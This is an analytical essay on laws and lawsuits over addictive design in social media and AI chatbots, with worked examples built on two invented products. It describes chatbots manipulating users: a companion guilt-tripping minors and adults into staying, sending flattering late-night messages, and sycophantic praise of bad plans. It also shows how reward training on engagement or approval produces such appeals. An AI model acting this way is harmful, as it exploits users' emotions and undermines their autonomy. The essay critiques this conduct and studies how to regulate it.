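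The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't bind that court, but NetChoice could face the same problem if it again sues on behalf of its members without showing how each feed works. NetChoice's objection about adults may be stronger than it was in California, because New York has published final rules on age assurance and a judge can assess their actual burden. New York's midnight limit on notifications also resembles the part of SB 976 that Davila blocked.

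Ten days earlier, NetChoice had sued separately over New York's warning labels. In *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) writes for the association that the state is forcing websites to act as its mouthpiece. A label raises a different free-speech problem from a feed rule because it compels the company to speak. Courts are more tolerant of compelled warnings that are factual and uncontroversial. That standard will be harder to meet for New York's labels than for cigarette labels, because studies haven't settled how much harm particular features do. A court has already blocked a similar Colorado measure, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. NetChoice (2026) also filed a complaint against Minnesota's warning law in April.

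A federal judge blocked Virginia's one-hour limit in February 2026, even though it doesn't compel speech or define an addictive feature. A time limit restricts everything a child might read or watch after the hour is up. Virginia's would have stopped a 15-year-old from watching a long church service on YouTube, while allowing the same child to watch religious programmes for hours on a streaming service.

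A 2025 Arkansas law tried to regulate platforms by effect, barring practices that evoke addiction or compulsive behaviour in minors. *Internet group files another federal suit over Arkansas social media laws* (Conduit News, 2025) reports that NetChoice objected in its complaint to rules that depend on the impact speech has "on any user". A federal judge blocked the law that December. He found the addiction provision too vague because a company couldn't tell beforehand which child's reaction would put it in breach.

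California's earlier Age-Appropriate Design Code had similar problems in court. The Northern District of California (2025) blocked it for a second time. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted part of that order but kept the code's rule on dark patterns blocked. The rule covered designs that lead children to do something "materially detrimental" to their well-being, a standard the judges considered too unclear.

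These rulings are a bad sign for Vermont, which NetChoice sued in November, but Vermont's statute is more precise. A judge can apply its test of disrupted daily activities instead of relying only on the word "compulsive". However, the statute lacks a clear defence for companies that took sensible precautions, and this is likely to matter more in court.

### Suing over a defective design

A family whose child has been harmed can sue a company for negligence, which requires companies to take reasonable care, or under product liability law, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective products. Neither claim requires a statute on addictive design. A jury decides whether the particular design was unreasonable and whether it harmed that child.

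The main obstacle to these lawsuits is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Parents generally can't recover damages from Instagram for a stranger's post that encouraged their daughter to starve herself, so their lawyers have to argue that the app would have harmed her whatever the posts said.

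Two judges who oversee large groups of these cases have disagreed about which claims can proceed. In the federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked in 2023 whether a company could fix each alleged defect without changing what it publishes. A company could add parental controls, make accounts easier to delete or let users limit their own time, so she let those claims continue. She held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and recommendation algorithms.

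In the California state cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims because she didn't think social media fitted the law's idea of a product, but she allowed negligence claims. She reasoned that a feature such as infinite scroll can itself cause harm, even though it also leads the user to more posts. Infinite scroll was therefore a possible source of liability in these cases, although it was protected in the other set.

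Kuhl's cases produced the first verdict. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers blamed features including infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications for her compulsive use, depression and anxiety. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. The jurors were told to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

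In March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it to punish the companies. Meta's share was $4.2 million. According to the Associated Press's summary, the jury concluded that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

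In the same week as the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties. That case mainly concerned misleading claims about safety and the exploitation of children, so it is less relevant to addictive features.

Six million dollars is a trivial sum for either company, but there are many more plaintiffs. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, counts 2,400 addiction suits in the federal group. If each ended in the same award, the total would be:

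2,400 × $6 million = $14.4 billion

Many plaintiffs will have weaker evidence than Kaley, and some will lose. In August the Ninth Circuit let the federal suits go ahead without deciding how far Section 230 protects the companies. It held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*), so Meta must wait for a judgment before it can appeal on that ground.

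Four states were also due to take Meta to trial on 18 August, seeking $1.4 trillion. Meta has settled with state attorneys general in what the law firm Lowenstein Sandler calls a historic agreement. School districts have had less success in California's state courts, where an appeals court refused in November to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four of them, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

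A jury can consider how several features affected one person, which is hard to do with any list or definition. But engineers can't tell from a verdict that Instagram's design was negligent whether they should remove infinite scroll, send fewer notifications or both. The instruction to ignore content is also hard for jurors to follow, for the same reason that Vermont's similar rule is awkward.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

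Chatbots change the Section 230 argument because the company's own model writes the replies. This weakens the company's claim that it merely published someone else's words, but the company can still argue that the replies are protected speech.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to companions on Character.AI, including one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The companies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that users have a First Amendment right to receive what a chatbot writes.

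In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies had compared chatbots to films and video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway thought they hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together should count as expression in the same way.

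She also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app itself, not ideas or expressions within it. Failing to check users' ages and giving users no way to exclude indecent material fall on the product side. A companion's plea for the user not to leave is much harder to classify. Its exact words look like expression, but if the company trained or instructed the model to respond to every goodbye this way, the pattern looks like a design choice that the company could test and change.

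Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families before a jury heard the case, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Matthew and Maria Raine's suit against OpenAI raises the same issue for a general-purpose assistant. They sued in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and allege that ChatGPT's memory, human-like empathy and tendency to agree with him were design defects that made him dependent on it.

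### Which definitions have survived

So far, judges have been most receptive to rules that apply regardless of a post's content and are clear enough for a company to check its compliance in advance. Most of the rulings below are preliminary, and a full trial or an appeal could change the results.

| Kind of rule | Example | Result by early December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed defined by data | California's SB 976 | In force; appeal pending | Clear definition; companies haven't shown that their feeds carry a message |
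| Default on who can see posts | California's private accounts | Upheld | Applies equally to every message |
| Ban on showing particular information | California's like counts | Blocked | Depends on what the platform says |
| Compulsory warning | Colorado's labels | Blocked | Makes companies speak for the state |
| Limit on time | Virginia's one hour a day | Blocked | Restricts too much lawful speech |
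| Ban on causing addiction | Arkansas's 2025 law | Blocked | Too vague to follow |
| Negligent design | Los Angeles verdict | $6 million; on appeal | Jury found that the design harmed one user |

These rulings favor definitions that have little to do with addiction. California's SB 976 passed the vagueness test because nobody has to decide whether a feed is compulsive, while Arkansas's law failed because it named the harm it was meant to prevent. A legislature could define a feature precisely and also require the state to prove a specific harm, such as lost sleep. Such a law would be clearer than Arkansas's and narrower than California's.

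The chatbot laws that take effect in January will be harder to defend if courts decide that a model's output is speech. New York forbids a chatbot to flatter a minor or offer a personal opinion, so a violation depends entirely on what the chatbot says. This restriction resembles the rule on like counts and would probably face strict scrutiny. Washington's ban on feigned loneliness has the same weakness, although a state has a stronger interest in stopping software from pressuring a child than in hiding like counts.

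A duty to end the conversation when a user asks to leave would be easier to defend, since it applies equally to every conversation. New York's limit on using what a child said previously regulates data, as SB 976 does. But Davila upheld SB 976 because he found no message in a personalised feed, and it is much harder to argue that a chatbot's reply has no message.

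## One companion and one assistant put through every test

Legislatures wrote most of these laws with one kind of product in mind, but a chatbot app can combine a ranked feed, push notifications, a subscription and a character who seems fond of the user. It can therefore pass one test and fail another. Two invented products make it easier to see where the results differ.

### The two products

The companion is a free app with 8 million monthly users, 400,000 of them minors. It plays a character called Milo, who has a face and a childhood and supposedly has feelings. It remembers everything the user has told it. It sends up to three push messages a day, such as "I keep thinking about what you said last night", some of them after midnight. About 60% of its replies to goodbyes contain an appeal to stay, such as "Already? I get so lonely when you go." A separate tab scrolls endlessly through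 characters that other users have made, each with a picture and a written greeting. The app ranks these characters using the user's past chats.

The assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that its maker markets for work and study. It remembers earlier conversations. It is warm and tends to agree with users and praise their plans. Every answer ends with an offer, such as "Shall I turn this into a checklist?" A paid plan costs $20 a month and renews automatically. Users can join in two taps, but to cancel they have to open a desktop browser, complete a seven-question survey and get through three screens of discounts.

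A 40-year-old man and a 15-year-old girl use both products. We assume that each law applies where they live, that both companies are large enough to fall under it, and that the EU's proposals pass unchanged.

### The feed law covers the characters but not the conversation

New York's SAFE for Kids Act covers feeds of media that users made or shared. The character tab qualifies because other users wrote the greetings and uploaded the pictures, and the app ranks them using information that Inside Privacy describes as "persistently associated with the user". The company would need to check the man's age before showing him the ranked tab, and get a parent's consent before showing it to the girl.

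Milo's replies don't fit, because the company's model writes them. A chat with another user's character is a harder case. That user wrote the description that shapes every reply, so the attorney general could argue that the replies are partly user-made. The argument would probably fail, since the model composes each sentence and the app isn't choosing from a pool of posts.

The distinction also affects whether the Act applies to the app at all, because an addictive feed must take up at least 20% of users' time. Suppose the average user spends 12 hours over six months browsing characters and 36 hours talking to them:

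share of time = 12 ÷ (12 + 36) = 25%

The Act applies. The company then makes the conversations more absorbing, and the time people spend on them rises to 60 hours:

share of time = 12 ÷ (12 + 60) ≈ 17%

The Act no longer applies, so the company can show the girl the ranked tab without asking her parents. This is a perverse result for a child-safety law, because the app becomes exempt by holding her attention for longer.

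California's SB 976 would probably treat the tab and the conversation the same way, though it sets no percentage. The assistant has no feed, so neither law covers it for either user.

### Nebraska's list and its exception for necessary features

Nebraska's list protects only minors, so it doesn't cover the man. For the girl, it includes endless scrolling, the timing and volume of notifications, and features that seek intimacy and increase use by creating the illusion of talking with a human. The goodbye appeals belong in the last group.

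However, the company must offer an opt-out only for features that are "unnecessary in order to provide" the service. It could argue that simulated closeness is the service, since a companion without it would be an ordinary chatbot. That is a fairly good argument for keeping Milo's persona but a poor one for the appeals and the midnight messages, because the app could keep the girl company just as well without them.

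Nebraska's list doesn't include memory, or the assistant's warm tone unless it is used to seek intimacy. The assistant's follow-up offer of a checklist shows the problem with the law's general wording. The offer encourages activity, as infinite scroll does, because it invites another message. But a checklist is often useful, and a user who doesn't want one can ignore the question. The law might cover the offer, but only if courts don't treat the list as complete. Nebraska's separate ban on dark patterns could cover the obstacles to cancelling when the company knows the customer is a minor.

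### The European proposals

The Digital Fairness Act would protect both users. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the leaked draft, lists features that would need an off switch under Article 17, including AI systems that simulate a relationship to keep people interacting and notifications unrelated to the user's own activity.

A reminder the man set himself would be related to his activity. A notification saying "I keep thinking about what you said last night" seems unrelated, but the company could argue that last night's chat was his activity. Then a companion with a good memory could make almost any notification look relevant. The Parliament and the Council could prevent this by exempting only notifications that the user asked for.

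The appeals may be unlawful even with an off switch. Article 10 bans manipulative interfaces, and the Act would treat the choice to keep chatting as a transactional decision. The experiment on goodbyes described earlier is useful evidence because every appeal it tested kept people chatting longer than a polite reply did.

The leaked blacklist might offer an easier route, since it includes repeatedly asking users to change a decision they have made, and a person who says goodbye has made one. One appeal may not count as repeated pressure, but three in a row should, and the authority wouldn't then have to prove any effect. The company would argue that the item concerns decisions about buying things, as most of the list does. Treating continued use as a transactional decision weakens that argument.

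The assistant's cancellation process would violate the blacklist for both users, because leaving is far harder than joining. Stanciuc adds that users would have to be able to cancel online in a few clicks. The assistant's tone and follow-up offers would probably be lawful even if users couldn't turn them off, unless the company had evidence that they led to compulsive use.

For the girl, Article 14 of the KIDS Act adds rules that cover both companions and general chatbots. According to Roeingh, providers would have to avoid features and system behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The appeals would very likely breach this rule, and Milo's persona might too. The assistant has a better defence because it doesn't claim to be her friend, although its warmth could still make it feel like one.

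### A clear case of manipulation without clear harm

The goodbye appeal is the clearest example of manipulation in either product. The user has just announced a decision, and the reply uses guilt to reverse it. If the girl types "I have to go" and is still chatting ten minutes later, the transcript shows both the decision and the reversal. New York legislators had this conduct in mind. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo on the state's new chatbot law describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside.

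The ban on manipulation in the EU's AI Act still requires significant harm. As with Anna, the hypothetical adult whose companion pleaded with her every night, the appeals alone would probably add only a few hours of use over several months. An authority would have to connect them to something worse, such as months of lost sleep, and rule out other causes. The companion is probably lawful under the Act when the man uses it. In the girl's case, the authority could use the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, but it would still have to prove significant harm.

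The assistant has the opposite problem. The AI Act's bans on manipulation apply to all AI systems, as Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, points out in Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*. Suppose the assistant praises the man's plan to put €60,000 of savings into a failing café, and he loses the money. The harm is significant, but ordinary enthusiasm is hardly a purposefully manipulative technique. If the cancellation process is just a series of web pages, the AI Act doesn't cover it.

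### American consumer law and the cancel button

The FTC's strongest case is against the assistant's cancellation process. Federal law requires a simple way to stop recurring charges, and a survey followed by three screens of discounts probably doesn't qualify. The result is the same whether the user is 15 or 40. If the process makes 100,000 people pay for two extra months each, they lose $4 million, and the company's billing records would identify them.

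A deception claim over "I get so lonely when you go" would depend on whether a reasonable user would believe the line. The man has read a notice that Milo is software, so he probably doesn't take it literally, even if it makes him stay. A claim on the girl's behalf would have a better chance if the company aims the app at teenagers. An unfairness claim for either of them would face the same problem as the case about late-night autoplay, because the user could arguably have avoided the harm.

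Companies can also be sued under state consumer laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Levy. The assistant's maker could face a similar claim over its agreeable tone if it advertised "honest feedback on your business plan" while the company's own tests showed that the assistant praised nine out of ten deliberately bad plans.

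### What the chatbot laws add

The chatbot laws cover the companion's conversation, which the feed laws don't. Washington's and Oregon's laws both specifically cover chatbots that feign loneliness when a minor wants to leave, so from January the companion's maker must take reasonable measures to stop it from making these appeals to the girl. New York's new law also prohibits the app from using Milo's persona and most of its memory features with her.

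The assistant probably falls under New York's law too, though Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) says no ruling has settled whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots. For the girl, the assistant would have to drop its flattery and most of its memory. It could keep the follow-up offer, because the only kind of engagement the law lists is engagement that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails.

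In New York, the man can use every restricted feature, but only after an age check, so a company can't avoid the restrictions by not asking how old its users are. The law firm Fox Rothschild contrasts this with most companion laws, which protect minors only if the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is under 18.

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) supports covering both kinds of product. It finds no meaningful policy distinction between AI companions and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design features. The two invented products partly fit this finding, since both have memory and might have been trained to be warm in the same way. But only the companion pleads with people who try to leave. A law that specifically covers this conduct can treat the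 products differently without classifying either as a companion.

### The results

| Test | Companion, adult | Companion, aged 15 | Assistant, adult | Assistant, aged 15 | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York feed law | Age check for the ranked characters | Parent's consent for the ranked characters | Not covered | Not covered | Whether users made or shared the media |
| Nebraska's list | Not covered | Opt-out for endless scrolling, messages and appeals | Not covered | Obstacles to cancelling possibly banned | Whether the law names the feature |
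| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | Off switch; appeals probably banned | Off switch; appeals probably banned | Obstacles to cancelling banned | Obstacles to cancelling banned | Likely effect, or a place on the blacklist |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposal) | Not covered | Appeals very likely banned; memory off by default | Not covered | Memory off by default | Likely emotional dependency; reuse of earlier chats |
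| AI Act | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Significant harm for the companion; manipulative technique for the assistant |
| FTC law | Appeals probably lawful | Appeals possibly deceptive | Obstacles to cancelling unlawful | Obstacles to cancelling unlawful | Recurring charge, or a believable falsehood |
| Washington and Oregon chatbot laws | Notices and crisis protocol | Reasonable measures against appeals | Probably the same, if covered | Few changes, unless praise has a forbidden purpose | Named conduct towards a minor |
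| New York's 2026 chatbot law | Allowed after an age check | Persona, appeals and most memory banned | Allowed after an age check | Flattery and most memory banned | What the chatbot writes or reuses |

Most of the rules on the companion's appeals and messages that would apply to the man are still proposals. Among the American laws already in force, only the subscription law would clearly require either company to change anything for him beyond notices and crisis protocols. That law covers the assistant's subscription, the part of the product least related to AI.

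### Memory as a benefit and a hazard

Memory makes both products more useful. The assistant can match an explanation to what the girl already understands, and the man doesn't have to explain his divorce to the companion every evening. But memory can also make an appeal to stay more effective. If the girl has told the companion that her brother moved out last week, it can mention her empty house when she says goodbye.

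Like New York's chatbot law, the EU's KIDS Act would restrict memory for minors. By default, neither product could reuse a minor's earlier conversations. The Commission's reason, cited by Roeingh, is that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

The EU proposal is better drafted than New York's law because it makes an exception for safety, which would cover suicidal thoughts and presumably a food allergy. But by default the assistant couldn't remember that the girl finds fractions difficult, because that isn't a safety matter.

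Neither law distinguishes between using memory to help someone with fractions and using it to make leaving harder. The rule suggested earlier would, because it limits what a chatbot may use its memory for. A regulator could enforce it without reading anyone's private chats. It could open 2,000 test accounts, mention a lonely week in half of them, and then say goodbye from all of them. If the accounts that had mentioned loneliness received many more appeals to stay, or appeals that referred to the loneliness, the product would be using memory to keep people from leaving.

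### When nobody designed the appeal

So far it hasn't mattered how the companion came to plead with its users. Suppose three companies sell identical companions, each of which makes an appeal at 60% of goodbyes. At the first company, a manager wrote an instruction for the model to sound sad when users leave. The second trained its model on engagement and the third on approval, and neither planned any appeals.

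In a common form of training, the developer rewards replies that score well while keeping the model fairly close to its original behaviour. If the training works perfectly, the odds of one reply against another change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in score ÷ β)

β stands for how strongly the developer holds the model to its original behaviour, and a lower value allows more change. Suppose the second company's model originally answers 1% of goodbyes with an appeal and the rest politely, so the odds of an appeal are 1 to 99. The company scores each reply by the chance that the user writes back, which is 30% after an appeal and 5% after a polite goodbye. If β is 0.05:

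new odds = (1 ÷ 99) × e^(0.25 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.0101 × 148 ≈ 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 mean that the model now makes an appeal at 60% of goodbyes. The engineers only rewarded replies that people answered, and nobody wrote an appeal or thought about goodbyes.

The third company never measured engagement. Its raters scored replies for warmth and gave the appeal 0.80 and the polite goodbye 0.55. The difference is again 0.25, so with the same β the model again answers 60% of users' goodbyes with the appeal.

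Tests of intention give different results for these companies. The first has a written instruction, which is about the strongest evidence of intention possible. The second wanted longer conversations but didn't choose the method. Its conduct might fall under a rule about purpose, such as Oregon's on rewards and affirmations meant to maximise time, but is less likely to count as "purposefully manipulative" under the AI Act. The third wanted its chatbot to be kind, so at launch it would breach almost no rule that depends on intention.

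Tests based on effect or conduct, such as the KIDS Act's rule on dependency and the Washington and Oregon rules on goodbyes, treat all three companies alike. This is better for the girl, because she receives the same message from all three.

Requiring intention is fair when such a reply is rare, because a company shouldn't pay a penalty for a sentence it never chose and may not have seen. That argument doesn't hold at 60%, because the company chose the training score, could have tested the result and earns money from the extra use. A test based only on intention would also reward companies for not checking what their products say.

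A company can also form an intention after launch. Suppose the third company discovers the appeals in March, learns that retraining would take a week, and leaves the model unchanged until September because people use it more. From March onwards, keeping the appeals is a business decision. The law could therefore require companies to stop harmful conduct whatever its cause, and reserve the highest penalties for those that planned it or knowingly let it continue.

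Roeingh sees a potential gap in the KIDS Act because Article 14 doesn't expressly mention model training. The article does cover the resulting behaviour, which narrows the gap, but a company could still comply by forbidding one kind of reply without changing the training score. If the second company forbids pleading but still rewards the model for replies that people answer, the model may learn to hint that it has one more thing to say, which was the most effective reply in the goodbye experiment.

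Something similar happened in practice in April 2025, though with flattery instead of goodbyes. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model excessively agreeable. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Early trials had suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. The company had chosen the signal and launched despite the testers' warning, although it hadn't intended to make the model flatter users.

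### The records that would settle it

A regulator who saw only the three companions' replies couldn't tell the companies apart. It would need records from inside each company:

- **Instructions to the model**, with the date and author of each change, would identify the manager at the first company.
- **Training objectives** would distinguish the second company from the third, provided they stated what each score measured, how much it counted and who approved it.
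- **Retention experiments** would compare people who received appeals with people who didn't, ideally including whether those who stayed were glad they had.
- **Measured replies** would give the share of goodbyes that drew an appeal from each version of the model.
- **Launch and repair decisions** would establish when staff learned of the problem and why they fixed it or left it alone.

Measured replies are the easiest evidence to get, because a regulator can run the test itself with simulated users. If it tries n goodbyes and finds no appeals, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. Finding none in 3,000 goodbyes therefore suggests a rate below 0.1%. With 2 million real goodbyes a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 2,000 appeals a day. No test can show that the rate is zero, which is a good reason to judge companies by the rate and by how they respond to it.

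The test should include long relationships as well as short chats, because a model that politely lets a new user leave might behave differently after the user has confided in it for six months. The regulator can simulate a long history, but only the company can compare real users over that time, so the retention experiments matter most for proving harm.

Some laws would produce part of this evidence. The FTC has demanded plans and research on engagement from seven companies, and California will require independent audits. Under the KIDS Act, providers would have to assess risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, but Roeingh notes that micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. EU law generally defines such firms by staff and finances, not by number of users. A companion with 8 million users and 30 employees might therefore be exempt, even though dependency may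 appear only after months of use.

### What companies ask of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for their models that cover some of the same conduct. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to be sycophantic, and since October 2025 it has discouraged language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. It also forbids them to adopt revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to flatter people or actively optimise for engagement or reliance. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as relying on Claude for code when they don't want to learn programming.

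Both documents protect adults as well as minors, and neither requires proof of harm. The companion's appeals to the man would therefore break both sets of rules, even though the AI Act probably doesn't protect him. The rules are also more permissive than New York's law, since they allow memory and a warm tone with a 15-year-old.

Anthropic's test of reflection resembles the question in the social media experiments of whether people would choose a feature in advance. It is a good standard but hard for a chatbot to apply during a conversation. The man may say he is happy to keep talking, and the model can't detect that he has stopped ringing his brother. A company could check by asking a sample of users a month later whether they were content with how much they relied on the product.

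These rules also mostly govern what the model writes, not the product around it. The assistant could fully comply with either document while its maker kept the seven-question cancellation survey. The rules would not stop a marketing department from scheduling notifications after midnight, unless the model itself controlled the timing.

The companies write, interpret and can revise these rules, and a user can't sue simply because a chatbot broke one. But a published rule may have legal consequences. If a company told the public that its chatbot didn't encourage emotional reliance, but in the company's own tests the chatbot answered 60% of goodbyes with appeals to stay, the FTC could argue that the statement was deceptive. That would be harder to argue if the company had described only what it wanted the model to do, so cautious lawyers have a reason to prefer vague aims. Legislators could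 remove much of that advantage by requiring large providers to publish, beside the rule against such appeals, how often their chatbots make them in tests.
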